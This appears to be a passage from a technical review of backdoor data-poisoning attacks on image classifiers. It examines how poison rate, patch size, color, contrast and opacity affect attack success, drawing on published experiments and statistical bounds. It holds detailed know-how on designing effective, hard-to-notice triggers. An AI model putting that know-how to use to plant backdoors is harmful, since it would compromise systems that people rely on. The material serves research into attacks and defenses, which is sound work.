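| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 5.00 points | 0.95 points | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 6.00 points | 3.30 points | 99.4% |
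| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 0.20 points | 0.10 points | 100% |

Logistic regression and the linear SVM, which both classify an image from weighted sums of its pixel values, lost much less accuracy when the falsely labeled images had a patch than when they had none. The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost little in either case. At poison rates of 5% and 10%, no model lost more than 0.7 points to the backdoor.

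Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images, so differences of about a point could be chance. The gaps of roughly 4 to 7 points in three of the rows are too large to be chance. But the two experiments differed in their false labels as well as the patch, because one spread the labels over all classes and the other used a single class. Khan and Abusaqer also didn't test neural networks.

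In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) describe a backdoor as "learning two classifiers in one". They define a model's memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of unusual inputs to which it could give arbitrary labels without changing its predictions on normal data. A model needs some of this capacity to learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on normal data.

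A linear classifier can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on clean images. Suppose one pixel is 0 in every clean image and the patch sets it to 1. The classifier assigns the target class when its weighted total is positive, and its totals on clean images run from −5 to 5. If training gives the pixel a weight of 10, every patched image gets a total between 5 and 15, so the attack always succeeds. The totals for clean images don't change, since 10 × 0 = 0.

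Peinemann and colleagues proved that if clean data never vary in the direction of the single poisoned example, a linear model trained with that example gives the same outputs on clean data as one trained without it. A photograph stamped with a patch is a harder case, because the mislabeled truck or cat in it can also change weights unrelated to the patch.

### When the patch is hard to detect

The argument above depends on the model being able to separate patched images from clean ones. Manoj and Blum prove that this can be impossible for a linear classifier with limited weights. Let γ be the largest distance that a boundary between the two classes can keep from the nearest clean image. The classifier must give every clean image a weighted sum at least 1 away from zero, on the correct side for its class. This requires a weight vector of length at least 1/γ, and the classifier may not use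 a longer one than that.

Now let the patch move each image by at most γ. It can then change an image's total by at most

(1/γ)·γ = 1

A clean image and its relabeled copy need totals of at least 1 on opposite sides of zero, so the totals must differ by at least 2, and the classifier can't fit both. The theorem extends this to patched images whose originals aren't in the training set, if there are enough examples. It doesn't determine which images the model will get wrong, so the backdoor could fail, clean accuracy could fall, or both could happen to some degree.

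Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, put a limit on the damage to clean images. They consider two classes and a trigger that adds the same values to every poisoned image. If the trigger is strong enough compared with the difference between the classes, then

clean error ≤ (r + h) / (1 − ρ)

Error here means the average gap between the model's estimated probability and the true one. The poison rate is ρ, and r is the model's error on the same mixture of clean and patched images it was trained on. The overlap, h, is the probability that a clean image differs from its class average, in the trigger's direction, by at least a quarter of the trigger's strength. A stronger trigger makes h smaller, because fewer clean images look as if they might contain it.

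Wang and colleagues also trained ResNet models with a 5% poison rate and a small square whose pixel value they raised from 1 to 30, on a scale of 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 82% at a pixel value of 1 and 93% at 30, while the share of patched images classified as the attacker's label rose from 51% to 99%. These results are only a loose test of the theory, which assumes a trigger that adds to the pixels under it. The square replaced those pixels, so it was nearly black and stood out in a bright photograph whether its value was 1 or 30.

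On MNIST, clean accuracy rose from 82% to 99% over the same range. The bottom right corner of every clean MNIST image is dark, so in principle even a pixel value of 1 there perfectly separates poisoned images from clean ones. The model still didn't learn to use such a weak signal reliably. The results don't include a model trained without poison, but 82% is very low for MNIST.

A patch that the model fails to learn doesn't always do this much damage. If an attacker poisons 1% of CIFAR-10, drawing the images evenly from the nine other classes, only 1.1% of trucks are labeled "deer". A model that doesn't detect the patch still makes the fewest training errors by classifying trucks as trucks. This would explain why NasNet kept 93% accuracy in Truong and colleagues' experiments even with the trigger that succeeded only 6% of the time. A small drop in clean accuracy is therefore not evidence that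 the backdoor works.

### Adding patched copies or replacing clean images

The loss of accuracy on clean images also depends on what the attacker does with the original images. Gu and colleagues kept them, while Abad and colleagues replaced them with the patched versions. Truong and colleagues also kept them, but removed one real target-class image for each patched image they added, so that every class stayed the same size. The table shows how each method would change CIFAR-10 if an attacker patched 500 images taken evenly from the nine non-target classes.

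| Method | Clean images left | Clean images left in target class | Images labeled as target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add patched copies | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Replace the originals | 49,500 | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Replace target-class images | 49,500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |

Either kind of replacement leaves the model fewer clean examples to learn from, which could lower its accuracy on clean images even if it learns the patch perfectly. This effect should be small at the rates in the 2023 grid, since the model still has at least 98% of the clean images. A researcher could measure it by training another clean model on only those images.

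Keeping the original images in the training set matters much more when an attacker poisons an entire class. For MNIST, *TEN-GUARD* describes patching all the zeros and labeling them as nines. The backdoored models still averaged 98.85% accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.02% for clean models, so the original zeros must have stayed in the training set. Without them, the models would have had no examples labeled "0" and would have misclassified about a tenth of the test images.

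Keeping the original images in the training set doesn't fully prevent the loss of clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues kept every original MNIST digit, and error on clean images still rose as they added more patched copies. Truong and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they poisoned more of the target class, which they attribute to the loss of real target-class images. But their validation data also contained patched images with false labels, which may account for some of the decline.

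### When the poisoned class is rare

Average accuracy can hide a large loss in a single class, as it did for the speed-limit signs in the 2017 experiment. The problem is worse for a rare class, because a few relabeled images can make up a large share of that class.

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a classifier to recognize vehicles from spectrograms, which are images of a sound's frequencies over time. Cars made up 84.4% of the roughly 9,600 recordings and trucks only 2.7%. Dahme stamped a 12×12 white square on 48 truck spectrograms and relabeled them as cars. These 48 were 0.5% of all recordings, but about 26% of the 182 or so trucks in the training set.

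The poisoned model classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the patch, so the high rate on patched trucks does not show that the backdoor worked. Dahme concludes that the model had too few correctly labeled trucks left to learn what a truck sounds like, and that the attack now worked through false labels alone. Relabeling 48 trucks without adding a patch had a similar effect, with 95.7% of trucks classified as cars.

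The 48 labels may not have caused the whole failure. Dahme reports that the clean model classified about 0% of trucks as cars. Trucks make up 2.7% of the data, so if that rate rose to 95%, overall accuracy should fall by about 2.6 points unless the clean model was already confusing trucks with some other class. It fell only from 87.6% to 87.44%. A model that always predicted "car" would score about 84%, so the clean model may already have misclassified most trucks. The poison counts are also questionable, because the 2% experiment reportedly relabeled 192 trucks, more than the training set contained.

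Whatever the cause, the attack success rate alone would have been misleading. Researchers should also report how often the poisoned model assigns unpatched images from the same classes to the target class. Here both rates were 94.87%, so the difference is zero. Testing patched images on a clean model, as Gu and colleagues did, wouldn't reveal this problem, because a clean model that recognizes trucks would pass the test.

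On a balanced dataset, high clean accuracy limits how much of the success rate can come from ordinary errors. The CIFAR-10 models in *TEN-GUARD* misclassified 9.22% of clean images on average. Even if they had labeled all of those images as the target class, that would be only about 10% of the clean images from the other classes, so most of the 98.89% success rate must come from the patch.

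## The size of the patch

In most experiments, a larger patch gives a higher attack success rate. Very small patches often fail, and enlarging a patch that already works raises the rate only slightly. The size at which a patch starts to work differs greatly between experiments, probably in part because some users retrain the whole network and others only its last layers.

### Width and area

A patch's size can be given as a percentage of the image's width or of its area, and the two percentages are very different. For a square patch on a square image, the area fraction is the side fraction squared, so a patch 8% as wide as the image covers 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of its area. The 3×3 square in the earlier worked example covers 0.88% of its image. A 16×16 patch on a 224×224 image is 7.1% as wide as the image and covers 0.51% of its area.

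Papers that give the patch size as a percentage may mean its width or its area. Abad and colleagues use the width in their own grid, but their table of earlier attacks lists sizes from 0.1% to 25% in one column without saying which measure each one uses. If "8%" in such a list is a width, the patch covers 0.64% of the image. If it is an area, the patch is 28% as wide as the image and covers 8% of it, which is 12.5 times as many pixels.

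Sizes in pixels are also hard to compare, because users often resize images before training. Suppose an attacker stamps a 16-pixel-wide patch on a photograph 1,000 pixels wide. If the user shrinks the photograph to 224 pixels wide, the patch will be 3.6 pixels wide, but its side fraction will still be 1.6%.

### Jumps in the 2023 grid

The patches in the 2023 grid had sides 4%, 6% and 8% as long as the image's, so they covered 0.16%, 0.36% and 0.64% of its area. In several settings, the success rate jumped between the 6% and 8% sizes. With a poison rate of 1% and a black patch in the bottom right corner, the success rate for ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 rose from 40% to more than 90%. For GoogLeNet, it rose from around 10% to more than 80% with a black patch in the top right corner.

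The attack on AlexNet trained on MNIST had a success rate of about 10% with white patches of the two smaller sizes, which may mean the model had no backdoor. The rate reached as much as 80% with the largest patch, so the attack seems to have gone from failing to mostly working when the patch's area grew by 78%.

A larger patch didn't always raise the attack's success rate. When Abad and colleagues put the patch in a corner of the TinyImageNet images, the rate usually stayed near 0%, whatever the patch's size.

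Two other triggers affect the whole image. One adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image, and the other warps the image slightly. At a poison rate of 2%, the faint pattern reached at most 90% and the warp at most 59%, while a small patch reached 99%. At 0.5%, the pattern reached at most 50% and the warp at most 12%. A trigger that covers more of the image can therefore still be less effective than a small patch if the change to each part is hard to detect.

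### Does size matter more than the poison rate?

Abad and colleagues conclude that patch size contributes more to the attack's success than the poison rate does. They doubled the patch's width, from 4% to 8%, and quadrupled the poison rate, from 0.5% to 2%. These changes are comparable in the sense that each multiplies the total number of patched pixels in the training set by four, since doubling the width quadruples the area.

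The evidence for the conclusion is weaker. With a side fraction of 4%, a higher poison rate could raise success sharply. With 8%, the poison rate made almost no difference. We would expect this if the larger patch already worked nearly every time at the lowest poison rate, leaving little room for improvement. These results show that a large patch can make up for a low poison rate, but not that size is generally more important.

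The result also depends on which values the researchers tested. A factor looks important if its range includes the point at which the attack starts to work. On CIFAR-10, the lowest poison rate tested amounted to 250 poisoned images, five times as many as Yang and colleagues needed for a 3×3 patch on a network without frozen layers. Testing 5 to 50 images instead might have made the poison rate look decisive.

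Freezing most of the layers may also have increased the effect of patch size relative to poison rate. If a small patch is lost in the frozen layers, a larger patch could fix that, but a higher poison rate couldn't.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, suggest the opposite ranking. They trained networks to drive a simulated car by copying recorded driving. This is a form of image classification because the network assigns each 96×96-pixel frame to one of five actions, such as "gas" or "turn left". In a clean-label attack, they patched only frames whose recorded action was "gas". They measured the control rate, the share of patched frames for which the network chose "gas". The baseline rate, from the comparison without a patch, was about 31%.

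The best support for their ranking comes from a patch filled with random noise. When they poisoned 5% of the "gas" frames, a 3×3 noise patch had a control rate of 80%. Enlarging the patch helped only up to a small size, and it remained less effective than a solid red patch. Poisoning 20% to 25% of the "gas" frames worked better than enlarging the patch and brought its control rate close to 100%.

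These results don't conflict with the grid if both factors have diminishing returns. Enlarging the patch then helps an attacker most when the patch is barely visible and there is plenty of poison, while adding poisoned images helps most when the patch is easy to see and there is very little poison.

### Larger patches in other attacks

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested three patch sizes on CIFAR-10 with the clean-label patch attack and the hidden-trigger attack, in which the patch appears only at test time.

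| Patch on a 32×32 image | Area fraction | Success, clean-label patch | Success, hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.88% | 86% | 20% |
| 5×5 | 2.4% | 97% | 33% |
| 8×8 | 6.25% | 100% | 69% |

They describe this as a strong correlation between size and success. The hidden-trigger attack gained 49 points and the clean-label attack only 14, but the clean-label attack already worked well with the smallest patch. The user retrained only the last layer in the hidden-trigger experiment but trained the whole network in the clean-label one, so the difference fits the idea that size matters more when layers are frozen. However, the attacks also differ in many other ways.

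Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how quickly a model learns a patch rather than only whether it does. Their models minimize

clean loss + β·(loss on poisoned images) + λ·(penalty on large weights)

The loss measures how badly the model fits the labels. The weight of the poisoned images in training is set by β, which ranges from 0 (no weight) to 1 (full weight). Cinà and colleagues raised β gradually and plotted the loss on patched test images, measured against the attacker's labels. If this curve falls steeply, the model learns the backdoor while the poisoned images still have little weight. A large value of the constant λ keeps the model's own weights small, which limits how complex the model can be.

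One experiment doubled the patch's width, from 3×3 to 6×6 on MNIST and from 8×8 to 16×16 on CIFAR-10. The models learned the larger patches faster, especially when λ was small. With the larger patches, fewer settings let a model classify clean images well and still resist the backdoor. These were simple classifiers trained on 1,500 images from two classes, so the exact speeds are weak evidence of how fast large networks would learn a patch.

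A short calculation shows why a larger patch should be easier for a linear classifier. Suppose the patch raises n dark pixels from 0 to 1, and the classifier must add S to its total to change an image's class. The cheapest way is to spread the work evenly, with an extra weight of S/n on each pixel. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, the cost is

n·(S/n)² = S²/n

With S = 6, the penalty is 36/9 = 4 for a 3×3 patch and 36/36 = 1 for a 6×6 patch, so doubling the width cuts it to a quarter. When the penalty is strong, the classifier may fit the clean images but fail to learn a small patch. Cinà and colleagues observed that the weights of linear classifiers grew as they learned the backdoor.

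In *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, Koffas (2021) found that larger triggers had higher success rates in almost all cases, across images, text and sound. The image triggers were squares, lines and scattered pixels that covered 64 to 289 pixels of a 32×32 image, or 6% to 28% of its area. The smallest was as large as the largest patch that Schwarzschild and colleagues used. At these sizes, the higher success rate may be partly due to the trigger hiding the object, which leaves the model less evidence for the true class.

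### A case in which size mattered little

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared eight attacks on CIFAR-10 while enlarging the patch from 2×2 to 5×5. The area grew more than sixfold, but the success rate of most attacks rose by less than 10%. Two attacks gained more than 30%. One had to work with the patch in any position, and the other used the reflection of a second image as its trigger. Pang and colleagues conclude that size has a limited effect unless the attack has extra constraints of this kind.

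The attacker in these experiments retrains the model and then gives it to the victim. This allows far more control than adding images to someone else's training set, which may explain why small patches worked so well. Pang and colleagues also report that even a single-pixel patch gave success rates above 95% in many attacks.

Their results on 224×224 images show that a larger patch can be much less effective than a small one if it is more transparent. The plain patch attack succeeded 90% of the time with an opaque 3×3 patch and only 11.4% of the time with a 7×7 patch at an opacity of 0.2. The larger patch covered more than five times the area, but its success rate was close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

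### Thin frames and sunglasses

In their face recognition experiments, Chen and colleagues compare two patterns that cover different amounts of the face: black-framed reading glasses with clear lenses, and purple sunglasses. In one version of the attack, the glasses were faint (0.2 opacity) in the training pictures and fully opaque at test time.

With 57 poisoned pictures, the medium-size sunglasses had a success rate above 90%, while even the large black frames reached only 7.25%. With 115 pictures, the medium black frames reached 22.13%. Overall, the black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned pictures as the sunglasses to work equally well.

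Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover a larger area around the eyes. But the patterns also differed in color, which could matter when a pattern is faint. At an opacity of 0.2, a black frame darkens the skin under it by only a fifth, which may look like an ordinary shadow. The purple tint of the sunglasses is less common on faces.

The sunglasses also worked better in a test with real glasses, although this time they were black and the reading glasses had red frames. This is some evidence that color was not the whole reason, but only five people posed for the photographs. When both patterns were opaque in the training pictures as well, 57 pictures were enough for a success rate of about 90% with either pattern at medium size. The covered area therefore seems to matter most when the pattern is hard to see.

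The black frames also show that size does not always matter more than the amount of poison. Poisoning ten times as many pictures, 577 in all, raised the large black frames' success from 7% to over 90% with no change in size. Every other pattern also passed 90% with 577 poisoned pictures.

### Where the gain stops

Carlini and Terzis varied the patch's width from 2 to 32 pixels on 224×224 pictures, with 75 poisoned pictures among 3 million. They trained eight models for each size and again measured the attack's strength with the backdoor z-score. The attack failed with a 2×2 patch but worked with a 4×4 patch. The score rose with patch size up to 16×16, which is about half a percent of the picture. Larger patches did not do significantly better, and the score may have started to fall at 32×32.

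Kalra and colleagues tested squares from a single pixel up to the full 96×96 frame, with five trained networks for each size. The control rate of the red patch leveled off at about 5×5 pixels, which is 5.2% of the frame's side and 0.27% of its area. To check whether this depended on the low poison rate, they repeated the test with 20% of the "gas" frames poisoned instead of 5%. The control rate again leveled off, between 5×5 and 10×10 pixels.

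This plateau is partly a ceiling effect. In a separate comparison, a 3×3 red patch already had a control rate of 96%, so larger patches could add at most four points. The noise patch's control rate also leveled off at a small size, but at a lower value, so something other than patch size must have limited that attack.

At least in this simulator, a larger patch didn't noticeably harm driving when the patch was absent. An attacker would still have a reason to keep the patch small, since a person is more likely to notice a large one.

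The next table puts the sizes from these experiments on one scale.

| Experiment | Patch | Side fraction | Area fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, opaque patch | 3×3 on 224×224 | 1.3% | 0.02% | 90% success |
| Carlini and Terzis | 4×4 on 224×224 | 1.8% | 0.03% | starts to work |
| Kalra and colleagues, red patch | 5×5 on 96×96 | 5.2% | 0.27% | levels off |
| Abad and colleagues, ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 | 8% of the width | 8% | 0.64% | over 90% success |
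| Schwarzschild and colleagues, clean-label | 3×3 on 32×32 | 9.4% | 0.88% | 86% success |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, hidden trigger | 8×8 on 32×32 | 25% | 6.25% | 69% success |

The area fractions differ by a factor of about 350, so no single percentage separates patches that work from patches that don't. Both experiments in which the user trained only a small part of the network are in the lower half of the table. They also used different datasets and attacks, so frozen layers are only one possible reason for their larger patches.

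### Why a patch can be too small

Kalra and colleagues propose that a patch reaches its full effect once the network's early layers can distinguish it from the rest of the image, and that enlarging it further gives the later layers no more useful information. The design of their network makes this plausible, but it remains a conjecture because they didn't examine the layers to test it.

Each convolutional layer in that network slides 3×3 filters over its input. A 2×2 patch never fills a first-layer filter, so the filter always responds to a mixture of patch and background. A solid N×N patch fills the filter at (N − 2)² positions, which is 1 for a 3×3 patch, 9 for a 5×5 patch and 64 for a 10×10 patch. Positions beyond the first few only repeat the same signal.

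Early layers also discard detail. In a ResNet-50, the type of image network that Carlini and Terzis used, the first layers reduce a 224×224 picture to a 56×56 grid, so neighboring grid cells are 4 pixels apart. Their attack failed with a 2×2 patch, which is half as wide as that spacing, and began to work with a 4×4 patch, which is equally wide. This match may be a coincidence, because each cell also responds to pixels outside its own 4×4 square.

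The 4×4 limit can't be strict, because the opaque 3×3 patch used by Pang and colleagues succeeded 90% of the time on pictures of the same size. Their attacker could retrain the network to respond to the patch.

Frozen layers may help explain the jumps in the 2023 grid. Abad and colleagues compared the output of AlexNet's feature layers for patches of different sizes and found visible differences. They attribute AlexNet's sensitivity to size to trainable feature layers, which can learn to spot larger patches, but they also describe those layers as frozen in their setup. If the layers were frozen, AlexNet was more likely sensitive to size because a small patch barely changed the layers' output.

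Resizing can weaken a small patch before the network receives the image. Suppose an attacker stamps a 2×2 patch on a photograph 1,000 pixels wide, and the user shrinks the photograph to a width of 224 pixels. The patch is now 0.45 pixels wide and covers 0.45² ≈ 0.2 of one pixel. If the resizing averages neighboring colors, that pixel becomes a mixture of 20% patch and 80% background.

Shrinking a patch can also destroy the pattern inside it. Schwarzschild and colleagues shrank the hidden-trigger patch from 8×8 to 3×3 and used it in place of the clean-label attack's usual 3×3 patch. The success rate fell from 86% to 2%, although both patches covered the same area. Lost detail may explain the drop, but the two patterns also differed in other ways.

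In the grid, Abad and colleagues enlarged the images instead, but they don't make clear whether they stamped the patch before or after doing so. If they stamped it before, on the original 32×32 images, side fractions of 4%, 6% and 8% would be 1.28, 1.92 and 2.56 pixels. If the software rounded these down, the first two patches would both be a single pixel and the third would be 2×2. This is speculation, but it would explain why success sometimes stayed flat from 4% to 6% and then jumped at 8%. If they stamped the patch after enlarging the images, even the smallest would be about 5 pixels wide, and rounding could not explain the jump.

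## The color, contrast and opacity of the patch

A patch usually works better the more it differs from what clean images show in the same place. The best color therefore depends on the dataset. A faint patch can work too, but the attacker needs more poisoned images. A model that has learned a faint patch usually responds even better to a stronger version of it.

### How color, contrast and opacity differ

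The color of a patch is the set of pixel values in the patch itself. Its contrast is the difference between those values and the pixels that it covers or that surround it. Opacity is how far the patch replaces the pixels under it. Rearranging the stamping formula shows how the three are related:

x' − x = α·(t − x)

The change in a pixel is the opacity α multiplied by the contrast between the patch t and the original pixel x.

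| Patch pixel | Original pixel | Opacity | Contrast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | Corner of an MNIST digit (0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White (255) | Corner of an MNIST digit (0) | 1 | 255 | +255 |
| White (255) | Corner of an MNIST digit (0) | 0.2 | 255 | +51 |
| White (255) | Bright sky (240) | 1 | 15 | +15 |
| Black (0) | Bright sky (240) | 1 | −240 | −240 |

A black patch in the corner of an MNIST digit is opaque but has no contrast with the black background, so the stamped image is identical to the original. A white patch with an opacity of 0.2 in the same corner produces the same image as an opaque dark gray patch with the value 51. In a photograph, the two would look different because the detail under the patch would show through only the transparent one.

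### Black, white and green in the 2023 grid

On MNIST, Abad and colleagues found that white patches in the corners worked and black ones had low success rates. The black patches could not have worked because MNIST's background is already black, so adding them left the images unchanged. The model was trained on ordinary digits with false labels and tested on ordinary digits, so it had no patch to learn. The result therefore doesn't show whether black patches work on other backgrounds.

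In the middle of MNIST images, neither black nor white patches had much effect until they were 8% as wide as the image. Abad and colleagues attribute this to the patch covering part of the digit. Contrast is also less reliable there, because a white patch blends into the digit's white strokes and a black patch is visible only where it covers part of a stroke.

The most striking difference on CIFAR-10 was for GoogLeNet with the smallest patch and the lowest poison rate. The attack succeeded 10% of the time with a black patch in the top right corner and almost 90% of the time with a white patch in the bottom left. Color is a likelier cause than position, because Abad and colleagues report that small white patches also did better than black ones when both were in the top right. They saw no noticeable difference between corners for small patches on this dataset.

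It is less clear why white did better. The average CIFAR-10 pixel is close to medium gray, so black and white contrast with it about equally. White's advantage appeared only in some cases, which suggests it depended on how GoogLeNet's frozen layers respond to bright and dark squares.

The green patch, with red, green and blue values of 102, 179 and 92, did best in several of the hardest settings:

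- In the corners of TinyImageNet images, where most patches failed, the largest green patch reached a success rate of up to 40%.
- In the middle of TinyImageNet images, every color worked, and green worked best.
- In the middle of CIFAR-10 images, small black and white patches failed on every network except AlexNet, while green ones worked.

Abad and colleagues conclude that the best color depends on the dataset and the model. Contrast alone would lead us to expect much the same, since the color with the most contrast depends on the background. Contrast fully explains the MNIST results, but not those for the green patch. The average color in CIFAR-10 is roughly (125, 123, 114), and its straight-line distance is about 209 from black, 233 from white and only 64 from this green. The green patch worked where the black and white patches failed, even though it had less than a third of their contrast.

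A better explanation may be that flat squares of this green are rarer in photographs than dark shadows and white backgrounds, which a model could confuse with a small black or white square. Abad and colleagues tested only one green, so their results don't show whether other strong colors would work as well.

### Colors that resemble the target class

*Color Matters* (2026) provides more direct evidence that contrast isn't the only factor that matters. It covers federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their updates. The model classified people's hair color, and the triggers were black or white face masks and sunglasses.

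When the attack made the model classify black hair as blond, changing the mask from black to white raised the success rate from 84.7% to 91.7%. In the attack from blond to black, the black mask succeeded 99.9% of the time and the white one 91.3%. Black sunglasses also did better than white ones in that direction, at 96.6% compared with 93.0%. Clean accuracy stayed between 86.5% and 88.9% for all four triggers.

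The mask worked better when its color was closer to the target class's hair color. The model may already associate light pixels with blond hair and dark pixels with black hair, which would give a mask of the matching color an advantage. Some of that advantage might exist even in a clean model. Contrast with the face is a less likely explanation, because the better of the two masks became the worse one when the target class changed.

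In *BadDet+* (2026), by contrast, color made almost no difference to the attack's success rate. The experiment attacked object detectors with blue, green, red, yellow and multicolored squares on pictures of traffic signs. *BadDet+* included red and yellow as hard cases because they can blend into the signs, but the blue square often had the lowest success rate, by a small margin. The multicolored square lowered one detector's overall accuracy more than the other squares did.

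These results are compatible with the 2023 grid, because the detector experiment had no black, white or faint squares. Strong colors may all be distinctive enough for a detector to learn, so the choice between them may make little difference.

### Fainter patches

An attacker may want a faint patch because people are less likely to notice it in the training data. Turner and colleagues started with a 3×3 patch of black and white pixels. To make it fainter, they added a fixed amount, called the amplitude, to the image's pixel values where the patch was white and subtracted it where the patch was black, then limited the results to the range from 0 to 255. With an amplitude of 16, a pixel with the value 90 becomes 106 where the patch is white and 74 where it is black. A white patch would need an opacity of about 0.1 to raise that pixel to 106.

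One clean-label attack, with "dog" as the target class, used patch amplitudes of 16, 32, 64 and 255 (full strength). With 75 poisoned images, the three fainter patches failed. With 300, which is 0.6% of the training set, all four worked. At that poison count, each doubling of the amplitude from 16 to 64 raised the success rate by about the same amount, but going from 64 to 255 made little further difference. An attacker with enough poisoned images could therefore use a patch at a quarter of full strength with almost no drop in the success rate.

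Truong and colleagues varied opacity in 432 training runs on CIFAR-10 and on a set of 4,242 flower photographs. They chose the target classes that had been hardest to attack and poisoned 5% or 10% of the target class. Higher opacity could raise the success rate significantly, and the attack worked best when people could clearly see the pattern. At high enough opacity, the backdoor sometimes survived retraining on clean data.

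All of these runs used patterns that cover the whole image, while the black square stayed fully opaque throughout. The difference matters most at high opacity, because an opaque square hides only part of the picture, while an opaque whole-image pattern replaces all of it. Every test image poisoned with that pattern is then identical, so the success rate can only be 0% or 100%. In one setting it was 0%, which Truong and colleagues attribute partly to the identical images and partly to noise in training. That result doesn't mean that a fully opaque patch would fail.

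Opacity also does not reliably indicate strength when the patterns differ. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Truong and colleagues gave each whole-image pattern the highest opacity at which it was not completely obvious. This was 0.1 for gray stripes and 0.5 for a "low-variance" pattern, which they made from a picture by keeping only its components in directions where the training images hardly vary.

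| Network | Stripes, opacity 0.1 | Low-variance pattern, opacity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90% | 55% |
| NasNet | 63% | 6% |
| NasNet-Mobile | 79% | 16% |

The stripes had a higher success rate on every network at a fifth of the opacity.

Cinà and colleagues also used a whole-image pattern to study visibility. They set its maximum intensity to either 10, which is almost imperceptible, or 75, and trained a simple classifier on top of a frozen AlexNet to distinguish trucks from tench, a kind of fish. The loss on patched images fell faster with the more visible pattern, so the classifier learned that backdoor more easily. Like larger patches, the more visible pattern also reduced the number of settings at which the classifier could both classify clean images well and resist the attack.

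A trigger that people barely notice can still work with very few poisoned pictures. Chen and colleagues blended either a cartoon of Hello Kitty or random colored noise into whole face pictures. At an opacity of 0.2, the cartoon looked like a watermark, while the noise was still hard to see. When they attacked a face recognition network in which the user retrained only the last layer, the cartoon needed 1,154 poisoned pictures to reach a success rate of 92.7%, while the noise needed only 11 to reach 99.86%. The noise was blended in more strongly than the cartoon in both training and testing, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two patterns.

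### A statistical account of trigger strength

Wang and colleagues offer a more precise way to think about contrast. Their limit on the error for clean images has a counterpart for patched ones:

backdoor error ≤ (r + h) / ρ

The backdoor error is the average gap between 100% and the probability the model assigns to the attacker's label. As in the limit for clean images, ρ is the poison rate, r is the error on the poisoned mixture and h is the overlap.

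If the poison rate is 5%, r is 0.001 and h is 0.01, the backdoor error is at most 0.011/0.05 = 0.22. If a stronger trigger cuts h to 0.001, the limit falls to 0.002/0.05 = 0.04. These are upper limits, not predictions, but they show why overlap is so damaging when the poison rate is low, since dividing by 0.05 multiplies it by 20.

The overlap depends on the trigger's strength relative to how much clean images vary in the same direction. For a trigger with a strength of 40, the overlap counts clean images that differ from their class average by at least a quarter of that, or 10. If clean images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 in that direction, about 32% of them differ by at least 10. If the standard deviation is 2.5, only 0.006% do, so the same trigger is much easier to tell apart from ordinary variation.

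Wang and colleagues prove that, for bell-shaped data, the best trigger of a given strength points in the direction in which clean images vary least. They count an attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the model's errors on clean and patched images both shrink as fast as a clean model's error. At a fixed poison rate, the trigger strength needed for success grows with the square root of the logarithm of the training-set size, so going from 50,000 images to 3 million would raise it by only about 17%.

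In a test of the theory on simulated two-dimensional points, the two classes differed only horizontally, and the points also varied most in that direction. A trigger that moved points vertically gave the lowest error on poisoned points, and triggers that moved points farther worked better.

This could explain the green patch. In photographs, red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together as the scene gets brighter or darker, so the balance between them varies less than the brightness does. Black and white patches differ from the average image mainly in brightness, while the green patch differs mainly in color balance. If brightness had a standard deviation of 60, for example, and the gap between green and the other two colors had a standard deviation of 15, white would be about two standard deviations from the average CIFAR-10 color and the green patch about five. Nobody has tested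 this explanation on the grid, and the real figures could be different.

The theory fits the low-variance pattern from Truong and colleagues less well. That pattern was designed to lie in directions where clean images hardly vary, yet it did much worse than the stripes. One possible reason is that the theory compares triggers of equal strength, and the low-variance pattern may have been weaker even at its higher opacity. Another is that the error r depends on what the network learns, and a pattern that is easy to separate from clean images in principle can still be hard for a particular network to detect.

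The MNIST experiment with faint squares clearly illustrates the second problem. Wang and colleagues prove that any trigger succeeds, however weak, if it lies in a direction in which clean images don't vary. The table gives the results for their 2×2 square. The square's pixel value is also its contrast because the corner it covers is always black.

| Contrast, out of 255 | Patched images given the attacker's label | Clean accuracy |
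|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 82% |
| 3 | 91% | 89% |
| 10 | 97% | 98% |
| 15 | 97% | 99% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% |

The attack needed a contrast of about 10 to work well without a large loss of accuracy on clean images. This is still very faint, at 4% of the full range. Even at a contrast of 1, the patch must account for most of the attack's 72% success rate, since the model misclassified only 18% of clean images.

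### When the patch looks different at test time

The patch may look different at test time than it did in training, either because the attacker changes it or because lighting or a camera does. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 square made of black pixels and gray pixels with the value 128. They trained a VGG-19 and a ResNet-34 on data with a poison rate of 25%. At test time, they kept the square in the same place and varied only the gray value, from 0 to 255. The success rate fell sharply as the gray pixels got darker but didn't fall as they got brighter.

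Contrast within the patch is a likely reason. The gray pixels have a value of 128, close to the average brightness of CIFAR-10, so they stand out from the black pixels next to them much more than from the rest of the picture. The difference between the gray and black pixels is 128 in training, rises to 255 when the gray pixels become white, and disappears when they become black.

Chen and colleagues found the same asymmetry for patterns blended over the whole picture. The table gives the success rates for the random noise pattern.

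| Poison count | Training opacity | Test opacity 0.1 | Test opacity 0.2 | Test opacity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.1 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| 115 | 0.2 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| 577 | 0.1 | 28.0% | 85.9% | 99.9% |
| 577 | 0.2 | 6.8% | 75.0% | 100.0% |

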